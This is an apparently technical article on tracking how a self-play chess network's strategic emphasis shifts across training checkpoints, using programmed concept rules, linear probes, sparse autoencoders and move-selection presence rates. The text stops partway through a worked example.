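# Tracking how a game-playing network's strategic emphasis changes during training

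## What is measured, and what it could show

A neural network that learns a board game plays very differently halfway through training than at the end. Researchers who save copies of the network along the way can give each copy the same positions and compare the moves. If the copies from 20,000 and 200,000 training steps prefer different moves, the later copy's moves may serve different goals, or they may only serve the same goals better. One way to investigate is to count how often recognisable features, such as a threatened queen or an exposed king, appear in the positions that each copy's moves produce. Counting needs little more than a rule for spotting the feature, but it is harder to decide what a rise or fall in the count means.

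Strong human players notice such differences. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, showed Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, games between copies of the program AlphaZero from different stages of training. He attributed the main difference between the copies from 32,000 and 64,000 steps to their understanding of king safety. The later copy may recognise dangers that the earlier one misses, or it may give safety more weight when safety competes with something else. Kramnik also remarked that the earlier copy underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own, which sounds more like missed dangers than different weights. But a sample of games can't really settle which explanation is right.

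### The network and its training loop

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is the usual example, and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero and several smaller research networks use the same approach. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network passes the board through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new set of numbers, called activations. The chess network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 20 layers, with 16,384 activations at the end of each. Two further parts turn the last set of activations into a policy, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value estimate, a number between −1 (a loss for the player to move) and +1 (a win) that predicts how the game will end.

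The program can search before choosing a move instead of playing straight from the policy. Plaat (2026), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, compares this to how human players look ahead in their heads. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program starts from the current position and walks down one possible continuation after another. At each point it favours moves that have a high probability under the policy, that have led to good value estimates so far, and that it has not yet tried often. When a walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the averages for the moves that led there. In the training runs of McGrath and colleagues, the program made 800 walks before each move. The share of walks that went through each available move then serves as a new set of move probabilities, generally better than the policy's own.

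Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out how the network learns from this. The parameters start at random values, so the first games are close to random play. The program plays both sides of every game (hence "self-play") and picks each move by search. When a game ends, the rules give a score z of −1, 0 or +1 for a loss, a draw or a win. Training then adjusts the parameters, on batches of 4,096 stored positions, to reduce the quantity

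l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves a. The term (z − v)² pulls the value estimate v towards the actual result. The sum pulls the policy p towards the search probabilities π, so that the policy comes to guess at once what the search found by looking ahead. The last term, in which θ stands for the parameters and c is a constant, only discourages large parameter values. The improved network then guides the search in the next games, the search supplies better moves to imitate, and so on round the loop.

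A checkpoint is a copy of the network's parameters saved during training. McGrath and colleagues trained for a million steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, which gives about a thousand fixed versions of the network. Each can produce a move in any position, either from the policy alone or after a search. The two moves can differ, so a comparison across checkpoints has to use the same method throughout.

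### Concepts and probes

Comparing strategy across checkpoints requires a vocabulary for describing positions. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others return a score, such as one for how freely the pieces can move. People define these concepts in advance and independently of the network, so the same function applies unchanged to every checkpoint.

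Some concepts in the literature lack this property. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Some of their concepts describe what the agent will do later, such as the direction in which it will next push a box off a given square. The correct label for such a concept depends on the agent as well as the board. That suits a study of planning, but in a comparison of checkpoints, the labels for the same position would change as the agent's behavior changed.

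The running example comes from Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*. They trained a network by self-play on Los Alamos chess, a variant without bishops on a 6x6 board, for 400 rounds of 500 games each. The small board lets groups without a large company's computers run the experiment. One of their concepts is whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. A slightly different version, "the opponent's queen is attacked", is more useful for judging moves. It is 1 if the side that has just moved has a piece attacking the enemy queen, and 0 otherwise, including when the enemy has no queen left. Since it is now the opponent's turn, they can often move the queen away, so the concept records a threat that may or may not lead to a gain.

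A short program can check this rule directly on the board. A probe tests whether the network's activations carry the same information in a form that is easy to read. A researcher runs thousands of positions with known answers through a frozen checkpoint and records the activations at one layer. A small model, usually a weighted sum of the activations, then learns to predict the answer from those activations alone. Probe accuracy is this model's accuracy on positions it did not train on.

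Looking inside the network for something already visible on the board can show how the layers rearrange that information. As McGrath and colleagues point out, no layer can add information that the input lacks. But if a weighted sum of the raw board can't show whether the queen is attacked, and a weighted sum of the tenth layer's activations can, then the layers in between have extracted that information.

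### Probe accuracy, value estimate and presence rate

A probe's success in detecting a concept does not show how much weight the network gives that concept when it plays. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists the usual inferences from a probe's success, which are that the representation is a good one for the property in question, or that the information is readable or extractable. The probe may not even have found the concept, since McGrath and colleagues concede that it could be detecting another quantity that tends to accompany it. Hammersborg and Strümke give the example of material advantage. Their networks encode which side has more pieces, and a human player would use that to guess the winner, but the probe does not reveal whether the networks make the same connection. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the probing work of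 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

A separate measurement concerns the value estimate. For each checkpoint, McGrath and colleagues fitted the formula

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

where the c's are six concepts from the chess engine Stockfish, among them material, mobility and king safety, and the function tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to +1. The fit uses no internal activations at all, only the concepts and the network's verdict on each position. A large weight w means that the verdict tends to go up when the concept does, with the other five held fixed. It is a statement about what goes together in a given set of positions, so it does not show that the concept causes the verdict. Nor does it say anything directly about which move the checkpoint would choose.

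The presence rate is the share of selected positions, the positions that result from a checkpoint's chosen moves, in which the concept is present. If a checkpoint moves in 1,000 positions and the opponent's queen is attacked after 200 of those moves, the presence rate is 20%. Computing it doesn't require activations or value estimates. Whether 20% is high depends on how many of the legal moves leave the queen attacked, so interpreting the rate requires a baseline.

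Each of these quantities can change while the others stay the same, as a small example shows. In a 6x6 position with White to move, there is a White knight on b1 and the Black queen is on d5. If the knight moves to c3, it attacks the queen. If White instead pushes the pawn from e2 to e3, nothing attacks the queen. The example uses a few thousand hypothetical positions with a choice like this, and an early and a late checkpoint that differ in only one respect. All the numbers in this example are invented.

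| Difference in the late checkpoint | Probe accuracy | Weight in predicting the value estimate | Presence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A middle layer encodes queen attacks more simply | 70% → 95% | 0.10 → 0.10 | 20% → 20% |
| The value estimate rises when the queen is attacked | 95% → 95% | 0.10 → 0.30 | 20% → 20% |
| The policy favours knight moves towards the centre | 95% → 95% | 0.10 → 0.10 | 20% → 35% |

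In the top row, the middle layer now represents the knight's attack on d5 in a form that a weighted sum can detect. The later layers produce the same outputs as before, so the checkpoint gives the knight move the same probability and the resulting position the same value.

In the middle row, the late checkpoint predicts a better result for White once the knight is on c3, yet its policy still gives the pawn move a higher probability. This mismatch can last only if the moves come from the policy alone. With search, a changed value estimate will probably change some of the moves too, and since the policy is trained on the results of search, it should eventually change as well.

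The bottom row matters most for anyone counting concepts. The policy now plays the knight to c3 more often, perhaps because a knight reaches more squares from there, and the knight happens to attack the Black queen from that square. The presence rate therefore rises by 15 percentage points, although the network neither encodes nor values queen attacks any differently.

A real network's internal signals can favour a different move from the one it chooses. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela Chess Zero favoured the winning move but the final policy chose another. Probes on the activations could still identify the next move the winning side would need with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was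 also higher after the winning move than after the move it preferred. Predictions based on the activations or the value estimate would therefore usually have been wrong about which move the network chose.

The researchers found such puzzles in several Leela networks, but these figures describe a single trained network, so they show the quantities differing at only one moment. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) followed an AlphaZero-style agent through 21 training checkpoints in Hex, a board game in which the players try to connect opposite sides of the board. For most of the patterns they tested, the agent's play began to improve before probe accuracy did. They think the search found the useful moves first and the network learned them afterwards. If so, a study that relied on probes alone would date the change in play too late.

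### The reward counts only results

The training formula has no term for queens. A White win scores +1 whether it comes after a slow endgame or after White takes the queen on move ten. So training can make attacks on the queen more common only if the moves that produce them tend to do well in the search and in finished games, or if they occur alongside other moves that do. An attack on the queen, like every other concept one might count, is therefore at most a means to winning.

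Hammersborg and Strümke suggest why attacking the queen might matter early in training as a means of winning. The queen on average controls more squares than any other piece, so for a player who moves almost at random, it is a simple proxy for the ability to deliver checkmate. A stronger network has better guides to winning, and its presence rate for attacks on the queen might fall for that reason alone, even if winning is as much the target as before.

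In one sense, the answer to the opening question is no at every checkpoint, because the same formula drives training at 20,000 steps and at 200,000. But the network's leaning towards some means over others can change. Such a leaning counts as a learned priority if it is a disposition to choose a concept over the alternatives, including when that concept conflicts with others. A checkpoint with a learned priority for attacking the queen would tend to play the knight to c3 even in positions where the pawn move keeps its own king safer. A checkpoint that fails to detect the danger to its king would play the same move, and the presence rate would be the same for both.

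A learned priority can also make a network lose games. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on their puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so training on those positions would have pushed the policy towards the solution. Such positions most likely never came up in training. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which made sense across its training games, and carried that preference over to rare positions where safe play misses the win.

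## Building concept detectors that stay comparable across checkpoints

A count of attacked queens depends on a detector that checks each position for an attack on the queen. If the detector changes between 20,000 and 200,000 training steps, the count can change even when the moves stay the same. Researchers can build the detector in four ways, which differ in what they hold constant.

| Detector | What can differ between checkpoints | What it can confuse |
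|---|---|---|
| Programmed rule | The positions | The programmer's definition with the idea players have in mind |
| One probe on a fixed reference network | The positions | The concept with something that usually accompanies it |
| A new probe for each checkpoint | The positions, the activations and the probe | A concept that has become easier to read with one that has become more common |
| One fixed direction for all checkpoints | The positions and the activations | A concept that the network now encodes differently with one that has become rarer |

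### Rules and reference probes

The rule for attacked queens reads only the board, so a position gets the same label whichever checkpoint produced it.

*General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of such rules in Ludii, a system that runs many different board games. Ludii had 428 programmed concepts at the time, and it measures some of them by playing out games and averaging how often something happens. In random games of Havannah, which a player can win by closing a loop or by connecting certain regions, 73% of wins came from loops. Piette and colleagues caution that such frequencies depend on which agent plays. This dependence is what a comparison of checkpoints should measure, since the rule stays the same and only the player changes.

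A rule can still miss what players mean. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) counted four adjacent Go stones of one colour in a row as a "wall", but conceded that players might use a different threshold. They didn't attempt rules for vaguer ideas such as influence. Even simple concepts need a precise definition. Hammersborg and Strümke list a concept as "Checkmate is available", but the caption to their results describes it as whether the opponent could mate the agent in one move. Counts based on the two definitions would not be comparable. Rules borrowed from a chess engine can also change when the engine does, so it makes sense to fix the version, as McGrath and colleagues did with Stockfish 8.

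When nobody can write a rule that detects a concept, people have to label example positions, and a probe can extend those labels to new positions. To keep counts comparable across checkpoints, a researcher trains the probe once on a reference network, such as the final checkpoint, and freezes both. The reference network then processes every selected position, regardless of which checkpoint selected it.

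The probe may have learned the wrong thing, though. If the attacked queens in its training positions are usually far from their starting square, the probe may respond to any queen that is far from its starting square. A checkpoint that draws the enemy queen out would then get a higher count even if it didn't attack the queen more often. The probe's error rate can also differ between the chaotic positions of an early checkpoint and the orderly ones of a late checkpoint, so it should be measured on both.

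Labels from people bring their own errors. Tomlin and colleagues also took labels from 458,182 comments that volunteers had written on Go games, marking a position as positive for a term if the comment used it. Commentators mentioned things that had not happened on the board and left out what seemed obvious. The researchers scored their probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For the two networks they studied, the average AUCs were 0.96 and 0.98 with labels from rules, and 0.68 and 0.70 with labels from comments. They attributed much of the gap to noise in the comments. A count that relied on probes trained on comment labels would be rough at best.

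### A new probe for each checkpoint, or one fixed direction

Training a new probe for each checkpoint lets the detector change along with the network. In an invented example, two checkpoints choose identical moves in 1,000 positions, and the queen is attacked after 200 of those moves. The early checkpoint's activations represent the concept poorly, so its probe labels 290 positions as attacks. The late checkpoint's probe labels 210, so the count falls by 80 even though play hasn't changed.

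A probe trained on an early checkpoint can fail on later ones if its weights are kept fixed, because nothing in training keeps the concept's encoding the same. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe classifies a position as containing the concept if its activations lie far enough along that direction. Suppose a layer has only two activations. At the early checkpoint, an attacked queen produces (1, 0) and a safe queen produces (0, 0), so a probe that checks whether the first number exceeds 0.5 makes no mistakes. Further training then rotates the representation by 90 degrees, so that an attacked queen produces (0, 1), and the later layers adjust to match. The network plays exactly as before, but the old probe misses every attacked queen because the first number is now always 0.

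In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) kept probes fixed while a language model went on training, and the probes decayed to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The information was still there. An affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift), fitted between the two versions' activations on the same inputs, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) gives rotation a larger role, both between separately trained models and between checkpoints of a single run.

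Other results are more encouraging for fixed probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful prompts can carry over to a successor model even though the representation has rotated. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to forecast a model's performance on benchmark tasks. A probe from step 200,000 still reached an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, though a different type of probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56 when applied to later checkpoints.

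None of these tests involved a board game, and none of the encouraging ones began from an untrained network, as self-play does. AlphaZero's layers also set negative activations to zero, which rules out most exact rotations, although two groups of activations could still swap roles. I expect a fixed direction to be least reliable early in training, when the network changes fastest. Researchers can test a direction on the same labelled positions at every checkpoint. If it fails, those labels are enough to train a new probe, though if the labels came from a rule, researchers could use that rule to do the counting without a probe.

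### What a probe adds to a rule

So where a rule exists, the count should use it. A probe can help explain the count. Suppose the presence rate for attacked queens rises after 150 rounds of training, but probes show that the network has encoded such attacks since round 30. The rise then probably has a cause other than learning to recognise the attacks. If the rate rises but probes can't find the attack in any layer, the attacks may be a by-product of another habit, such as moving knights to the centre. A failed probe is weak evidence, however, because the network may encode the concept in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

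The right way to compare checkpoints is to train a new probe on each one, as McGrath and colleagues and Hammersborg and Strümke both did. McGrath and colleagues reason that if the probes are always trained the same way, differences in accuracy between layers or checkpoints must come from the network's representations.

### Training a sparse probe

The researcher first uses a rule to label each position, with yᵢ = 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and keeps equal numbers of positions with each label. The probe's input is zᵢ, the position's activations at one layer of the frozen checkpoint. In AlphaZero, zᵢ contains 16,384 numbers.

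The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An output above 0.5 counts as a yes. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (σ(w·zᵢ + b) − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

over the N training positions. The first part is the average squared gap between the probe's output and the label. The term ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, known as an L1 penalty. It charges for every weight in proportion to its size, so a weight that improves the fit by less than it costs ends up at exactly zero. The surviving probe uses few activations, which makes it harder to fit accidents of the training positions with 16,384 adjustable weights. It also means that a high score points to a compact encoding.

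The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hammersborg and Strümke fixed it at 0.01, while McGrath and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.1 for each yes/no concept, using positions held out from both training and the final test.

A sparsity penalty can also make a probe's score understate what the network encodes, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with the capture of a queen. In their example, a group of activations, one for each square, contains all the information needed, because the activation for the queen's square is positive whenever an enemy piece can take her. But captures happen more often on some squares than on others, and the penalty may leave weights only on the common ones, so the probe misses captures on the rare squares.

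The last step is a test on positions that played no part in the fitting. If the held-out set is half positive and half negative, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, so both groups rescale the result:

score = 2 × accuracy − 1

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that labels every position as having the concept scores 0. Hammersborg and Strümke held out a fifth of their 500,000 positions for each concept. A probe that labelled 85,000 of those 100,000 correctly (an invented figure) would have an accuracy of 85% and a score of 0.70. Their verbal description of the score is the one to follow when reimplementing the method, because the printed formula sums signed errors and would give a perfect probe a score of −1.

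For concepts that take a range of values, such as mobility, McGrath and colleagues drop the function σ and report r², the share of the variation in the concept that the probe accounts for. They repeat the procedure for every concept, layer and checkpoint.

### Human games or games between checkpoints

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games, removed duplicate positions, and trained each yes/no probe on between 50,363 and 100,000 positions. They used the same data for every checkpoint. If each checkpoint had supplied its own games, a change in probe accuracy could have come from a change in the positions it tended to reach.

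No such archive exists for miniature chess, so Hammersborg and Strümke had all their checkpoints play one another, with noise added to the choice of moves. They sampled and labelled a tenth of the positions from these games, and repeated this until they had 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative positions for each concept. Pooling games from many checkpoints keeps the data from favouring any one of them, and the noise makes the games more varied.

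Each set of positions fits part of the training run badly. Human games contain few of the positions that a near-random player produces, so an early AlphaZero checkpoint may score low partly because the boards are unfamiliar. The mixed pool includes such positions, but its contents depend on which checkpoints the researchers saved and how much noise they added. A different pool might give the same networks different scores.

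Both groups also appear to have split their data by position, so neighbouring positions from one game could end up in both the training and test sets. McGrath and colleagues recognise a similar problem in training AlphaZero itself, where they limited the number of positions from each game because successive positions are strongly correlated. Keeping all positions from a game in the same set would test a probe more strictly.

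### Hammersborg and Strümke's two small chess networks

Hammersborg and Strümke trained two networks. The smaller one learned Silverman chess, which is played on a 4x5 board, in 100 rounds of 250 games. The other is the 6x6 Los Alamos network of the running example. It had twice as many filters (pattern detectors) in each layer, and it had skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The researchers probed both networks for the same four concepts: a material advantage, an available checkmate, a possible capture of the opponent's queen, and being in check.

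In the 4x5 network, material advantage became detectable first, followed by the threat to the opponent's queen after about 30 rounds and the mating attack after about 50. All the scores levelled off by about round 100. By then the network was drawing almost every game. The researchers had built the full search tree for that board and found that a draw is the result of perfect play.

Being in check remained only weakly readable throughout training. This surprised the researchers, because check sharply restricts the legal moves, and a network that predicts moves should benefit from recognising it. They suggest the cause is the ratio of legal to illegal moves, which is smaller on the 4x5 board, but they did not test this. The network may also have encoded check in a form that a sparse weighted sum can't detect. In either case, the network learned to play optimally without a strong readable encoding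 of a basic concept, so a low probe score does not necessarily mean poor play.

The 6x6 network showed many of the same trends, but two of its concepts, material advantage and the available checkmate, could be detected before training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and its skip connections, which can preserve information from the board by accident. The threat to the queen emerged mainly in the first layers and check mainly in the last, close to the part that outputs the moves. Unlike the smaller network, it learned to represent check, and this representation kept improving throughout training. Its concepts continued to develop even after it had found a winning style of play.

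All of these curves plot probe accuracy, corrected for guessing. Hammersborg and Strümke did not report presence rates, so their results do not show whether either network attacked queens more often after round 30 than before. The probes also ran on a common pool of positions rather than on the moves each checkpoint would choose.

Hammersborg and Strümke later moved to full-sized chess. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), they probed 12 checkpoints of Leela Chess Zero, from a family of networks with AlphaZero's architecture, for eight concepts. Check was the first concept to become strongly readable, followed quickly by threats to either side's queen. The researchers found the curves strikingly similar to AlphaZero's, but they could not align the two runs step by step because the number of games between Leela checkpoints varies. They also report the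 better of two settings of λ for each probe, which can slightly inflate a score if the same held-out positions are used both to choose λ and to calculate the score.

### Controls

The untrained 6x6 network shows why a probe score needs a baseline. If a concept scores 0.6 before training and 0.7 afterwards (invented figures), training accounts for at most 0.1 of the final score. An untrained network can score well because its random layers mix the inputs into thousands of new combinations, some of which happen to help the probe predict the concept. Tomlin and colleagues compared one of their trained Go networks with a random network of the same design and found that Go terms were significantly more predictable from the trained one.

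Probing the raw input shows what the layers contribute. The number of pieces each side has is easy to read from AlphaZero's input and stays easy to read at every layer and checkpoint, so a high score for that concept is not evidence of learning. An untrained network is also needed as a control, because if a probe can detect a concept in a random network but not in the raw input, the score comes from the architecture. A concept can count as learned only if its score improves on both controls.

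The most common control replaces the labels with random ones. In Hammersborg and Strümke's check, the probes then scored about 0 in every layer, as they should. I think this check is weaker than it looks, because nothing a probe learns from randomly labelled training positions can help with the held-out ones. Even a probe powerful enough to work out the concept by itself would score about 0. The check mainly catches mistakes in the procedure, such as the same labelled positions appearing in both the training and held-out sets.

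In their study of Hex, Lovering and colleagues used a more demanding version. They rearranged the contents of the cells in the same way on every board, then trained a second probe on the network's activations for these scrambled boards. The scrambled boards contain the same information, but the network's knowledge of which cells are neighbours no longer applies. The difference between the two probes' accuracies, called selectivity, estimates how much the network contributes beyond what a probe could learn alone. They also made the negative examples resemble the positive ones, moving only the pieces of the pattern at random, so that a probe could not succeed by counting pieces.

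Even a well-controlled probe can succeed for an uninteresting reason. Tomlin and colleagues included ordinary words as controls, one of which was "opponents". Their probes predicted its appearance in comments with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.89, better than for most of the Go terms, including "ko", a repeating capture. They think such words tend to accompany certain Go concepts.

### Features nobody named

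Rules and probes both start from a concept that somebody thought to define. A network trained by self-play may also rely on patterns that have no name, and a study that counts only named concepts would miss a shift towards them. Sparse autoencoders can search for such patterns without labels. As *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) sets out for networks trained on chess and Othello, a sparse autoencoder approximates a list of activations x as

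x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature vector, and each f(x) is a number that is never negative and usually zero. An encoder computes these numbers from the activations, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the activations. A feature can serve as a detector that counts a concept as present when f(x) exceeds a threshold. Someone names the concept afterwards by looking at the positions where the feature is most active.

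Researchers have tried this on chess networks. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) used a variant to find features that distinguish one set of Leela's activations from another, and sorted those features into a taxonomy of strategic concepts. *Playing Dumb* (2026) extracted 16,384 features from each of two parts of Maia-2, a chess network trained on human games. An autoencoder can rebuild activations well without capturing anything about chess, so the researchers also checked how well the best features matched 93 labelled concepts.

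Some features are hard for a person to describe. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to predict when each feature would be active from hand-written yes/no properties of the game. These properties gave a nearly perfect description of 35.8% of the autoencoder features in layer 0 but only 6.8% in layer 5, where nearly perfect means an F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses) above 0.99. Across the features studied, 13–20% had no adequate description in terms of these properties. The network had learned only to predict legal moves from random games, so it had no strategy to represent, and I expect strategic features to be even harder to describe.

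Separate autoencoders number their features independently, so feature 500 at the early checkpoint has no connection with feature 500 at the late one. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) matches features in a language model by running the same inputs through neighbouring checkpoints and measuring how strongly each early feature's activity correlates with each late feature's. An algorithm then pairs the features one to one to maximize the total correlation.

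But a feature with no match at a later checkpoint may still be present in the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained autoencoders on the language model Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, and only 30% of the features were shared. The network was the same each time, so all of the mismatch came from the autoencoders. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the overlap between such runs also rises as the autoencoders are trained for longer. A low match rate between two checkpoints is therefore hard to interpret without the match rate for two autoencoders trained equally long on one checkpoint.

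A close match between features can also be misleading. In McCann's experiments on separately trained models, 98% of feature vectors had a close counterpart, but an autoencoder from one model reconstructed the other's activations less accurately than a constant guess. Correcting for a rotation fixed this. This is puzzling because a large random rotation should have separated the feature vectors too, but it is a reason to test whether a matched feature works on the other network.

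*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes how one feature can split into several in another autoencoder, or lose some of its cases to a more specific feature. If a feature for attacks on the queen lost the knight attacks to a separate feature, its count would fall even if the network's play had not changed.

Training a single dictionary on several checkpoints gives each feature the same index in every checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) did this for pairs and triplets of language-model checkpoints. Reconstruction was mostly good, but when the checkpoints were further apart in training, it got somewhat worse and more features were never active. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compared several approaches on the output weights of a small language model. An autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones. Shared dictionaries could reconstruct both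 early and late checkpoints, but they needed many extra parameters for each checkpoint.

To count concepts in selected positions, a researcher can skip this matching, train one autoencoder on one reference network, choose a feature, and run every checkpoint's selected positions through that network and autoencoder. But the reference network may no longer represent a pattern that mattered to an earlier checkpoint, and the count would then miss it. If someone can work out what the feature responds to and write it as a rule, the rule will be a better detector than the feature.

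## Choosing positions and computing the presence rate

A rule for attacked queens labels any board it receives, so the rate also depends on which boards a researcher gives it. The researcher has to choose the positions in which each checkpoint moves and how to turn the checkpoint's output into a move. Different choices can produce very different rates, even with the same rule and the same network.

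### What counts as the selected move

The simplest method takes the top move, the one with the highest probability under the policy. This is the move the checkpoint would play if it had to choose without search. However, this method ignores how close the runner-up was. If a checkpoint gives a knight move a probability of 0.31 and a pawn move 0.30, only the knight move counts, and a little more training can reverse the two. Such reversals partly cancel out over thousands of positions, but they make the curve jump when the set is small.

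The researcher can instead draw a move at random according to the policy, so that the pawn move comes up 30% of the time. This shows how the checkpoint spreads its preference over all the moves. Adding up the probabilities of the moves that produce the concept gives the average that endless draws would approach, so the researcher doesn't need to draw any. McGrath and colleagues used the same kind of measurement for AlphaZero's openings, following the policy's probabilities for particular moves without any search.

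The two methods describe players of very different strength. Sandmann and colleagues entered the same Leela network in a tournament both ways. It reached 2268 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength in chess, when it played its top moves, and 1367 when it sampled them. With a gap that size, the weaker player would expect about one point in 180 games. Small probabilities on bad moves add up over a game, and they also affect the presence rate. Suppose an early checkpoint puts half its probability on a favourite move that doesn't attack the queen and spreads the other half evenly over all the legal moves, a fifth of which do. Its sampled rate is 10%. If a later checkpoint has the same favourite but spreads only a tenth of its probability, the rate falls to 2%, although the top move is the same. (These figures are invented.)

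A third option is to let the checkpoint search and record the move it then plays. This describes the complete program, and it's the natural choice for studying how the system would behave against an opponent. But a change in the rate could then come from either the policy or the value estimate. The result also depends on how long the search runs, as Sandmann and colleagues found on their Leela puzzles, so every checkpoint needs the same number of walks. Search takes more compute, too. Running 10,000 positions through 1,000 checkpoints takes 10 million evaluations with the policy alone, and up to 8 billion with 800 walks per move.

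The broadest option counts every position reached in games the checkpoint plays. This measures how common the concept is in those games, not how often the checkpoint chooses it. A queen that stays under attack for six turns counts six times, and long games supply more positions than short ones. In self-play, the checkpoint also plays the opponent's side, so as it learns to attack queens, it may also learn to keep its own queen out of reach. The rate could then stay flat while both skills improve.

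Another problem with AlphaZero's stored training games is that the program did not always play the move it rated highest. McGrath and colleagues describe how it added random noise to the policy before each search, and how for the first 30 plies (single moves by either side) it chose its move at random, favoring the moves its search had visited most. In 80% of games it also resigned once the value estimate implied an expected score of 5% or less. A count over these games therefore includes many moves made partly by chance and very few positions from the end of a lost game. A researcher who wants to know how a checkpoint plays would do better to generate new games without this randomness. These games would need different starting positions, because games from the same position would be identical.

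### Fixed starting positions or the checkpoint's own games

McGrath and colleagues probed every checkpoint on the same human games because different policies lead to different positions. The same reason applies, perhaps more strongly, to counting moves. Suppose an early checkpoint brings its queen out at once and a late one keeps it at home. In the early checkpoint's games, the enemy queen is usually in the open, where many ordinary moves happen to attack it. The early checkpoint could then have the higher presence rate even if it is no more inclined to attack queens.

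With a fixed set, every checkpoint chooses moves in the same positions, so a difference in the presence rate must come from the moves. But the set may contain positions that a checkpoint would never reach. Training has had little chance to shape its moves there, so they may be poor evidence of how it normally plays. Using positions from the checkpoint's own games avoids this problem, but then a rise in the rate can come from a change in its choices or in the positions it reaches. The fixed set is the better main measure of what the network has learned to favour, and the checkpoint's own games can be used to check that the fixed positions are not too different from those it normally reaches.

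The presence rate also depends on which positions are in the set. When McGrath and colleagues moved from probes to the network's behaviour, they concentrated on openings, which human players have studied most. A rate measured on openings is weak evidence about endgames. For attacks on the queen, the set should include only positions where the enemy still has one.

Positions where the queen can be captured immediately need separate treatment. Suppose a White knight on c3 attacks the Black queen on d5. If White takes the queen, the concept is absent from the resulting position because there is no queen left to attack. If White pushes a pawn instead, the knight still attacks the queen and the concept is present. The better move therefore lowers the presence rate. A researcher who leaves such positions in the set could see the rate fall as the network improves and wrongly conclude that the network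 now puts less emphasis on attacking the queen.

The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied receives the last eight positions of the game as input. They removed duplicates by comparing FEN strings, a one-line notation that records the board, the side to move and a few other details, but not the preceding moves. If two games reach the same board by different routes, the network may choose different moves, so the researcher should store each starting position with its history and give every checkpoint the same history.

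### The four quantities

Let s be one of N starting positions and m a legal move in it. Let c(s) be the concept's value before the move and c(s, m) its value after, both judged for the player making the move. For a yes/no concept, these values are 0 or 1. Let n(s) be the number of legal moves in s and k(s) the number that produce the concept. The policy gives move m the probability p(m|s).

If each checkpoint selects a single move m* in each position, by taking its top move or by searching, then

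presence rate = (1/N) Σₛ c(s, m*)

If the study uses the whole policy instead,

presence rate = (1/N) Σₛ Σₘ p(m|s) c(s, m)

The other quantities are

baseline rate = (1/N) Σₛ k(s)/n(s)

selection effect = presence rate − baseline rate

expected concept change = (1/N) Σₛ Σₘ p(m|s) [c(s, m) − c(s)]

The last of these also works for concepts such as mobility, which take a range of values and so can't be counted as present or absent. Sandmann and colleagues used it to compare the layers of a single network.

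As an illustration, take one position with 20 legal moves, where nothing attacks the enemy queen yet and the policy is as follows.

| Moves | Number of moves | Probability of each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the queen | 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| One quiet pawn move | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All other moves | 15 | about 0.007 | 0.10 |

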